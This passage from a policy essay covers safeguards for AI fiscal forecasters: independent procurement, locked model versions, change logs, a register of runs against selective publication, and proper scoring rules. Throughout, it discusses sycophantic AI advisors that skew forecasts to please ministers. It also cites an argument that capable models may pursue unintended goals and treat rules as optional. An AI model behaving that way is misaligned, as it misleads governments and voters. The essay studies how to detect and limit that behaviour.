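The simplest way to weaken these incentives is to have someone other than the ministry buy the system. The national audit office could run the competition, with the ministry describing what it needs. The office would publish its scoring method beforehand, including the accuracy of blind forecasts and the gap between blind and informed runs. The contract should last beyond the next election, and the office should be able to end it early only for reasons listed in the contract, such as a failed test. The supplier then gains nothing by pleasing the minister,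 unless the minister can influence the audit office. Hungary's government put a loyal member of parliament in charge of its audit office, so the value of separate buying depends on how well the audit office is protected from such influence.

Between competitions, the ministry should use a locked version of the model, with its standing instructions, settings, data connections and search tools also fixed, since a change to any of them can change the forecast. If the audit office has a downloaded copy of the model, it can compute the file's digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the office has to rely on the developer's word and on repeating the same secret test tasks.

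No version can stay locked forever. Developers retire old models, and a ministry that kept one for ten years would miss large improvements. When it does change models, both should run on the same data for at least one budget, so that the council can separate two effects:

change in forecast = effect of new data + effect of new model

Suppose the old model forecast growth of 1.4 percent in spring. With autumn data, the old model forecasts 1.5 percent and the new one 1.9 percent, each averaged over many runs. The autumn data account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.5-point increase, and the new model for 0.4. The new model may well be better, but the ministry shouldn't present the whole increase as good news about the economy.

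A change log makes this possible. It should record who asked for each change, when and why, and how the system performed on the test tasks before and after. It should also list models that the ministry tried and rejected, because otherwise nobody could tell if it had tried five and kept the one with the most optimistic forecasts. Ministry officials should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them.

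### Auditors whom the principal doesn't pay

An auditor who needs the ministry's next contract has much the same incentive as the supplier. Parliament could instead appoint an auditor for a single term of several years and pay them from a fixed budget. The auditor would need access to the complete system and the change log, and the right to report to parliament without the ministry's approval.

EU Directive 2024/1265 requires regular evaluations of fiscal councils by independent evaluators, but it doesn't specify who selects or pays the evaluators. When the European Commission reported in December 2025, about two-thirds of the EU's councils had never had an outside evaluation.

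Finding people for this work may be harder than paying for computing. The median EU council has just four economists and legal experts. Several small countries could share an auditor and a set of secret tasks, although each would still have to test its own instructions and data.

### What American purchasing rules leave out

US federal purchasing rules address honesty more directly. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, limited agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which includes answering truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis, and acknowledging uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers.

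An advisor that changed its growth forecast to please an official would violate the first principle. But the order doesn't require a test that would reveal this, such as a comparison of blind and informed runs. It also doesn't stop an agency from writing slanted instructions or trying models until one gives a welcome forecast. The neutrality principle makes an exception for judgments that the user prompts, and sycophancy usually starts with the user's request.

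The order could even strengthen the incentive to please. It tells agencies to write the principles into their contracts and, if they end a contract because the supplier violated the principles, to charge the supplier for removing the model. The agency that uses the model therefore has a large say in whether it is truthful enough. An administration that considers an unfavorable forecast biased could treat it as a breach of contract, so an outside auditor should judge compliance.

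### Whether outside rules can correct a trained tendency

Protecting an advisor doesn't change what it learned in training. If a model is sycophantic, a ten-year contract and a perfect change log won't correct that, and these protections could make the model harder to replace.

Rules can still reduce the damage. They can exclude models that fail the tests and keep the minister's hopes out of the chosen model's instructions and data. A tendency to please has much less effect on a forecast if the model can't infer what would please anyone. The rules also give developers a commercial reason to train out sycophancy, because a sycophantic model would lose the competition.

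In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make a stronger argument for outside rules. They think training alone can't guarantee good behavior, because a capable model may develop goals its developer didn't intend and treat its rules as optional. They propose monitoring AI agents during their work and setting rewards and sanctions so that following the rules is each agent's best choice. Their paper is theoretical, mainly concerns groups of interacting agents, and assumes that the agents respond to sanctions. A locked forecasting model with no memory between runs can't learn from a penalty, so a ministry should aim its penalties at suppliers and officials.

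These protections do not correct shared optimism, which can be detected only by comparing the forecasts with outcomes and with forecasts from simple statistical methods. The contract should therefore protect the supplier when its forecasts are unwelcome, but not when they repeatedly do poorly in those comparisons.

### Whether a protected advisor escapes democratic control

Voters can remove a finance minister but not a fiscal council, let alone a model that auditors chose. Casey replies that councils exist to inform citizens, not to serve the interests of a finance ministry, a government or even a parliament. Under OECD principles, councils also shouldn't be responsible for value judgments about policy. The mandate for the opening example still lets the minister use a different forecast after explaining why.

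This answers only part of the objection, because forecasts affect what governments can do. When a fiscal rule depends on the forecast, a lower growth figure can force a government to raise taxes that nobody campaigned on. If the forecaster is wrong for years, as the OBR was about productivity, voters live with the consequences and cannot vote the forecaster out. The democratic case for protecting an advisor therefore depends partly on evaluating it regularly. Power over the system should also be divided. If the council writes the instructions, the audit office should buy the model and a third body should audit it.

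Parliament should keep the power to change or abolish the advisor, but it could require such changes to wait until after the next election. Hungary's parliament acted within weeks of an unwelcome report. A delay would have given voters a say first, although a determined majority could repeal the delay too.

Casey thinks the danger of retaliation may be overstated, because the OBR emerged stronger after the government sidelined it in September 2022. Hungary gives reason to doubt this, since its government retaliated against its fiscal council despite protests in the press and a bad reaction in financial markets. An AI advisor would probably have fewer defenders than either institution, because replacing software looks like routine administration. The law could make the replacement harder to overlook by requiring the minister to announce it in parliament, along with the auditor's test results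 for the old and new models.

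## Publishing forecasts, unused runs and errors

Even a well-protected advisor has little effect if its principal decides who sees its forecasts and when. Publication rules limit that control by fixing the date of the forecast and requiring a public account of its errors years later. An AI advisor needs an extra rule because it can easily produce a hundred forecasts, and the principal could publish only the most favorable one.

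### Fixing the dates

A government that chooses the date of a forecast can wait for better news. The Dutch budget always comes out on the third Tuesday of September, but in Britain the government picks the date. It has to give ten weeks' notice, which keeps the Office for Budget Responsibility from having to rush but doesn't stop a chancellor from waiting for good figures.

The rule should fix the date when the forecaster stops taking in new data, as well as the publication date. In October 2026 the OBR based its economic forecast on market prices from the two weeks to 19 August, and its budget forecast on interest rates from the week to 15 September. By the later date, markets expected the Bank of England's interest rate to be about a quarter of a point higher. The OBR estimates that a full point changes the government's debt interest by £16 billion, so the choice between these dates changed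 forecast debt interest by roughly £4 billion, more than a quarter of the government's £15 billion margin. The OBR used the less favorable rates for the budget, but a ministry that chose its cut-off after seeing the prices could pick the favorable date every time.

### Releasing a forecast to everyone at once

The OBR was due to publish its November 2025 report after the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, gave her budget speech, but outsiders could open it at 11:35 that morning, almost an hour before she began. According to HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026), someone had been trying to reach the file every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time, probably with automated software. Reuters broke the news at 11:41, and people then downloaded the full report at least 24,701 times. As Arab News' *UK budget watchdog head quits over early release of Reeves’ budget* describes, the public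 learned of £26 billion of tax increases before Reeves could announce them.

The OBR's own investigation traced the early release to a misconfigured web publishing process. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned the day the investigation reported. He later described the release as "a technical but serious error" for which he took full responsibility, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, found no sign of a hostile attack or of anyone publishing the report early on purpose. But it found that someone had also opened the March 2025 report 16 times before its release. Nobody can tell whether earlier reports were also opened early, because the OBR kept its web logs for only 12 months.

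The exposure was unintentional, but for six minutes anyone who found the file could have traded on it. A rule that everyone gets the forecast at the same time therefore depends on the computer system that releases it and on logs kept long enough for someone to check them.

The principal also sees the British forecast early by design. In October 2026 the chancellor and an agreed list of advisers and officials received a near-final draft six days before publication so that they could prepare the budget speech. In 2014 Treasury officials used this early access to request changes that weren't corrections of fact, and the OBR accepted a few, according to WiredGov's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report*. The changes made no material difference, but the public learned about them only because a parliamentary committee obtained the emails. The OBR now publishes a log of its contacts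 with ministers and their advisers, including the names of those who received the draft. With an AI-written report, the fiscal council could also publish every change made after the ministry saw the draft.

### Before or after the budget decisions

British and Dutch ministers both get an independent forecast before they settle the budget. The difference is that the Dutch public gets it too:

| Stage | Netherlands | Britain, October 2026 |
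|---|---|---|
| Before ministers decide | CPB publishes a forecast in spring | OBR sends a forecast privately to the chancellor on 18 September |
| While they finish the budget | CPB publishes an update in August | OBR sends updates privately between 2 and 22 October |
| Budget day | CPB publishes a note on what the budget changed | OBR publishes its forecasts with and without the new policies |

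HM Treasury argues that early forecasts should stay secret because publishing them would set off speculation about the government's response, which could unsettle markets. It also argues that ministers should be able to consider a range of options in private.

Curtice and colleagues accept that secrecy has these advantages but doubt that it still works. They argue that the forecast must go "to no one or to everyone", and that someone appears to have briefed selected parts of it before the November 2025 budget. That month the *Financial Times* reported that the government had dropped a plan to raise income tax rates. A leak inquiry interviewed more than sixty people without finding the source. Curtice and colleagues also point out that a government can't sensibly announce large tax rises as a complete surprise, so it will always have a reason to drop hints. They therefore want the OBR to publish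 its forecast before the budget, as the CPB does.

The size of forecast changes supports arguments both for and against publishing early forecasts. The MP Yuan Yang told the House of Commons that, before any new policies, the government's margin in the OBR's forecasts changes by an average of £21 billion every six months, according to Westminster Brief's *OBR: Resignation of Chair*. That is more than the current margin of £15 billion, so an early forecast could often show the government about to break its main rule, weeks before it had a plan to avoid this. But a change that large is also hard to keep secret, and people who hear about only part of it may misunderstand it.

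Britain has since moved toward more secrecy. The OBR used to send the Treasury several interim forecasts, but for the October 2026 budget the Treasury asked for only one. This may make the forecast a little safer from pressure, since a principal who sees fewer drafts has fewer chances to object. The Treasury also asked for more time between the economic forecast and the budget, so the forecast used older data, and oil and gas prices had risen further by the time the OBR finished its report.

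The most important step in detecting motivated optimism is to give the earlier forecast to someone outside the ministry who can later compare it with the published one. This can be done in secret. The benefit of early publication is that it lets parliament and the public debate the choices while ministers can still change them. The ministry in the opening example could publish its growth forecast weeks in advance and keep the budget forecast confidential until budget day. The growth forecast contains no tax plans, and many private organizations already publish growth forecasts of their own.

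### Showing the assumptions

A forecast is easier to bias in the parts nobody checks. Chote told the Treasury Committee that he wanted Treasury officials to expect the OBR to scrutinize even the dullest parts of the budget and to write three pages explaining anything they tried to hide there. That expectation may prevent more manipulation than the published explanations do.

Long reports also lose readers. When the OBR surveyed its readers, they asked for a shorter report with more in it. One solution is a brief summary backed by detailed tables and "ready reckoners", simple tools for working out how the forecast changes when an assumption changes. In the opening example, the ready reckoner could be a single sentence saying that if growth is 0.1 points a year lower, the deficit in year five is about 0.2 percent of GDP higher. Any member of parliament could then check the effect of the minister's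 growth rate without help.

The forecaster should also disclose when it didn't follow its usual procedure. In October 2026 the OBR reported that it had used the government's own cost estimate for one policy, without certifying it, because the government had changed the policy after the deadline.

### Explaining a different forecast

"Comply or explain" is a weak rule if any explanation is accepted. A minister who expects 2 percent growth when the council expects 1.5 can say that the government is confident in its reforms, which nobody can disprove.

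A useful explanation includes the assumption that differs, the size of the difference, and a figure that would soon settle the matter. For example, the minister could say that the government expects productivity to grow by 1.2 percent next year instead of the council's 0.7, and that it will return to the council's forecast if growth is below 1 percent. The council can then check one number a year later instead of waiting five years for the deficit.

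Even a good rule has little effect if nobody reads the advisor's forecasts. Ireland's Fiscal Advisory Council is independent and publishes its criticism of the budget, but the government "routinely" ignores it, according to The Irish Times' *Is it time to dissolve the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council?* (2026). The council may still have some influence, because budgets might have been looser without it. But a government can evidently ignore public criticism if voters and parliament don't act on it. This fits the evidence that more media coverage of fiscal councils is associated with less optimistic budgets.

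The British government also pays less attention than it once did to the OBR's report on long-term risks. Hughes told the Treasury Committee that the government used to respond with more than 100 pages. It now sends 10 to 20, and parliament holds no debate. Ministers can't avoid responding to the main forecast, because it comes out with the budget. The committee wants the government to make time for a yearly debate on the long-term report.

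An AI advisor attracts even less public attention, since it can't give interviews or appear before a committee. The law could therefore require the minister to answer questions about the AI's forecast in parliament on a fixed date, with the head of the fiscal council present.

### Accounting for errors every year

The last of the usual rules is a regular public account of past errors. British law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its forecasts every year and explain why outcomes differed. Its June 2026 report traced the missing £65 billion. Hughes says many other fiscal councils have copied these reports, and Chote noted that the Bank of England published its own evaluation in January 2026.

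These reviews can lead to changes. The OBR compared its long-run record with the Treasury's and found that it had done better in the first three years of the forecast but not in the fourth and fifth. Hughes told the committee that this finding prompted further work on the OBR's forecasting methods.

A yearly report is most useful if it always covers the same measures and horizons, because a forecaster that can choose what to report will tend to report its successes. The report should also include the minister's forecasts whenever they differ from the advisor's. Otherwise, a minister could reject the advisor's forecast every year without the public learning whose forecasts were usually right.

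### Why the final report isn't enough

All these rules assume that a forecaster makes one forecast. That is roughly true of an institution that needs weeks for each, but an AI system can repeat its work in minutes. Suppose repeated runs on the same data give growth forecasts that average 1.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. About 11 percent of the runs will forecast 2 percent or more. If each run costs $1.68, as in Miao and colleagues' experiment, the ministry can buy its way to the number it needs:

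| Runs | Chance that at least one forecasts 2 percent or more | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | $2 |
| 10 | 67% | $17 |
| 30 | 96% | $50 |

The ministry could then publish the chosen report with all its data and code. An outsider who reran the code would also get 2 percent, and a reviewer would probably find nothing wrong with the report, since selective reporting by AI analysts usually passes review. To interpret the report, the outsider needs to know how many other reports the ministry discarded.

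AI systems make it easier to find out which models were tried and discarded. Economists rarely write all of these down, but Miao and colleagues point out that an AI agent can record them automatically, along with its reasons.

### A register of runs

Some scientific journals deal with selective reporting by having researchers submit their plan before they see any results. A register of runs would do the same for an AI advisor. The fiscal council or the audit office could operate it in five steps:

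1. Before the first run, the council lodges the question, the standing instructions, the model version and settings, a list of the data, the number of runs, and the rule for combining them, such as taking the median.
2. It publishes a digital fingerprint of this entry, which outsiders can check later but which doesn't reveal the contents.
3. The system can run only through the register, which numbers and stores every run, including those that fail or that someone stops halfway.
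4. The council applies the rule it lodged and sends the result to the ministry.
5. On budget day it opens the entry and publishes the number of runs and the spread of their results next to the forecast.

If an official stops the eleventh run because the first ten were disappointing, the register will show ten complete runs and a gap. The ministry can start again with new data, but both sets of runs stay in the register.

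The register has to keep the results as well as the instructions for producing them. Miao and colleagues warn that developers' updates to language models limit exact replication, so a later auditor may be unable to repeat the runs.

The register does not capture tests that officials run elsewhere. An official could try thirty wordings on a public chatbot that uses the same model, then propose the one that gave the highest forecast. The register would contain a single, apparently honest entry. To make this harder, the council should have the final say on the wording and add some runs with its own paraphrases of the question. If the official's wording gives a forecast of 2 percent and the council's paraphrases average 1.5, the wording probably explains the difference. The council can also lodge the entry just before new economic data come out and run the system just afterward, so that nobody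 can test wordings on the same data beforehand.

### Confidentiality and cost

A complete register would contain unpublished tax plans and confidential data from companies and departments, so publishing all of it immediately would be worse than the OBR's accident. It might also discourage officials from asking useful questions. If questions appeared in the newspapers the next day, a minister who wants to know what a recession would do to the budget might not ask, or might ask an ordinary chatbot instead, which leaves no public record.

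Different parts of the register can therefore become public at different times:

| Part of the register | When it becomes public |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of each entry | Immediately |
| Instructions, model version and all results for the official forecast | Budget day |
| Number of scenarios that officials requested | Budget day |
| Contents of those scenarios | After two years |
| Personal and commercial data | Never, but the auditor can see them |

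The two-year delay is a compromise that gives ministers some of the private space HM Treasury wants, but lets parliament see the scenarios before most governments face an election. There is a precedent for releasing earlier forecasts. In November 2025, with the Treasury's agreement, the OBR published the government's margin in each private forecast round after the full report was out. The OBR's David Miles told the Treasury Committee that the margin had gone from slightly negative to slightly positive without any wild swings.

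The delay also leaves a lot of sensitive material in one place. The council should move files to the public website only at the moment of release, and keep its access logs as long as it keeps the runs.

Running two forecasts 50 times on each of three models would take 300 runs per budget and cost about $500 at the price in Miao and colleagues' experiment. Reading the runs would be a bigger burden, since many fiscal councils have only a handful of staff, but a council could read a random sample. If one run in ten has the same fault, a sample of 15 has a 79 percent chance of including at least one run with that fault.

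### Why a good track record can mislead

Publishing errors helps only if a bad advisor ends up with a worse record than a good one. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the economist Scott Page showed in *PNAS* in 2026 that this difference can take a very long time to appear. They define a rational sycophant as an advisor who supports actions despite expecting them to do harm on average, even though the rewards for good advice are as large as the penalties for bad advice. This happens when an action usually turns out well but is occasionally disastrous.

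Suppose a minister is considering a policy like this:

| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the country | Effect on an advisor who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | +1 | +1 |
| Failure | 10% | −20 | −1 |
| Average | | −1.1 | +0.8 |

The country should reject the policy because adopting it would lose the country 1.1 on average. But the advisor gains 0.8 on average by supporting the policy, and gains more if the minister likes being agreed with. A penalty of 20 for the advisor would solve the problem, but a minister can dismiss an advisor only once.

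If the advisor backs ten such policies and their outcomes are independent, all ten succeed 0.9¹⁰ = 35 percent of the time. A wise advisor backs only policies with a 1 percent chance of failure. These gain the country 0.79 on average, and ten in a row succeed 90 percent of the time. If a minister initially considers both kinds of advisor equally likely, ten straight successes should make the minister only 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.35) = 72 percent confident that the advisor is wise.

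Budgets can work the same way. A government that plans with almost no margin for error can spend more, and in most years nothing goes wrong, so an advisor who approves the plan looks sensible until there is a recession.

Axelrod and Page suggest that leaders should stop rewarding advisors for outcomes and look at the depth and coherence of their reasoning, according to Michigan Ross' *Behind every overconfident leader might be a ‘rational sycophant’*. They also recommend formal procedures for considering the worst case. Their model explains how sycophancy could benefit advisors, but the historical cases they mention, such as the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Vietnam War, illustrate the model without testing it.

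Judging the reasoning may work for people who have to defend their views in a meeting, but it is less promising for AI systems, which can write a coherent case for almost any conclusion, as the agents with opposing beliefs did. A better way to apply the idea to an AI advisor is to make it state the chance of the bad outcome as a number.

### Scoring probabilities instead of single figures

A single-figure forecast can leave out the risk of disaster and still be accurate by the usual measure, the average size of its errors. Suppose the ministry uses this measure to judge the advisor's forecast of the effect of the policy in the table. A forecast of +1 is exactly right 90 percent of the time and misses by 21 otherwise, so its average error is 2.1. A forecast of −1.1, the true expected value, has an average error of 3.8. The ministry would therefore reward the advisor for leaving out the risk.

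A probability forecast has to include it. To judge such forecasts, the council needs a *proper scoring rule*, which is a scoring method that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports its true estimate. The simplest is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is *q* and the advisor states *p*, the average score is

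(*p* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*)

The advisor can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Suppose the true chance that the deficit will exceed 3 percent of GDP is 40 percent. On average, an advisor that states 40 percent scores 0.24, while one that states 10 percent to please the minister scores 0.33.

The council can score a whole range of outcomes in the same way, by asking for the probability that growth will exceed 0 percent, 1 percent, 2 percent and so on, and averaging the scores. The OBR already publishes the information this requires. Its October 2026 forecast gives a one-in-five chance that growth in 2027 will exceed 2¼ percent and a similar chance that the economy will shrink. But these probabilities come from the OBR's past errors and don't reflect whether the present is unusually uncertain.

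Proper scoring doesn't remove the problem of short records. For the policy with a 10 percent chance of failure, an honest advisor that forecasts 10 percent scores 0.01 after a success, while a flatterer that forecasts 0 percent scores a perfect 0. After a failure, the honest advisor scores 0.81 and the flatterer 1. The honest advisor is better by 0.01 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.06. The council would need about (2 × 0.06 ÷ 0.01)² = 144 independent forecasts to tell them apart reliably. If it awarded a contract to whichever advisor scored better on ten forecasts, the flatterer would win whenever all ten policies succeeded, which happens 35 percent of the time.

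For rare disasters, the council can add a logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to what happened. This rule is also proper, and it penalizes false certainty much more heavily. When a disaster happens, an advisor that gave it a probability of 10 percent scores 2.3, one that gave it 1 percent scores 4.6, and one that gave it 0 percent gets an infinitely bad score. The flatterer would then lose the contract after its first failure, but that failure could still be a long time coming.

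An AI system has an advantage over a fiscal council because it can make far more forecasts. Besides growth and the deficit, it can forecast monthly receipts from each tax, the number of people claiming each benefit, and each department's spending. These forecasts can produce hundreds of scores a year, but the scores provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would, because one recession would affect many of them.

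### Keeping a record when the model changes

Independent fiscal institutions took two to five years to improve official forecasts, and they may have spent part of that time building a reputation. AI models are rarely current for that long. Miao and colleagues ran their agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment later that year, they could use Sonnet 5.5. A ministry that changes its model once a year will have switched about five times before anyone knows whether a model's first five-year forecast was right.

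The record should therefore belong to the office that runs the system, as it does at the OBR. Chote, Hughes and now Jonathan Haskel have chaired the OBR, and its staff and models have changed, but the public can still see that it has been too optimistic about productivity since 2010. An office with a record to protect has a reason to choose its models carefully. It also can't blame an error on a model it no longer uses, because it was responsible for choosing that model.

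The office's record is a weaker guide to how a new model will perform, so the council should test each version on past tasks before using it. This is fairly easy because the register contains the questions, the data available at the time and the answers of earlier models. The new model answers the same questions, and the council compares its scores with an earlier model's task by task. This removes much of the effect of luck from the comparison, since both models' forecasts cover the same recessions.

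However, a newer model may have read about the outcomes during training, so a fair comparison can use only outcomes from after its training data end. If the data end in June and the council tests the model in December, 30 monthly series, such as the receipts from each tax, provide up to 180 outcomes. None of these can test the model's forecasts of growth five years ahead. Short-term accuracy is a poor guide to long-term accuracy, since the OBR's forecasts were too pessimistic about the next year but too optimistic about the fifth.

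For the longer horizons, the council can keep running some retired models if it has downloaded copies. At every budget, it can give them the same questions as the current model without using their answers, which costs a few dollars a run. It can also score the five-year forecasts they made while in service. A retired model's record doesn't prove how its successor will do, but if several generations from different developers have all been too optimistic about growth five years ahead, the council should expect the same from the current model and publish a corrected forecast next to the model's own.
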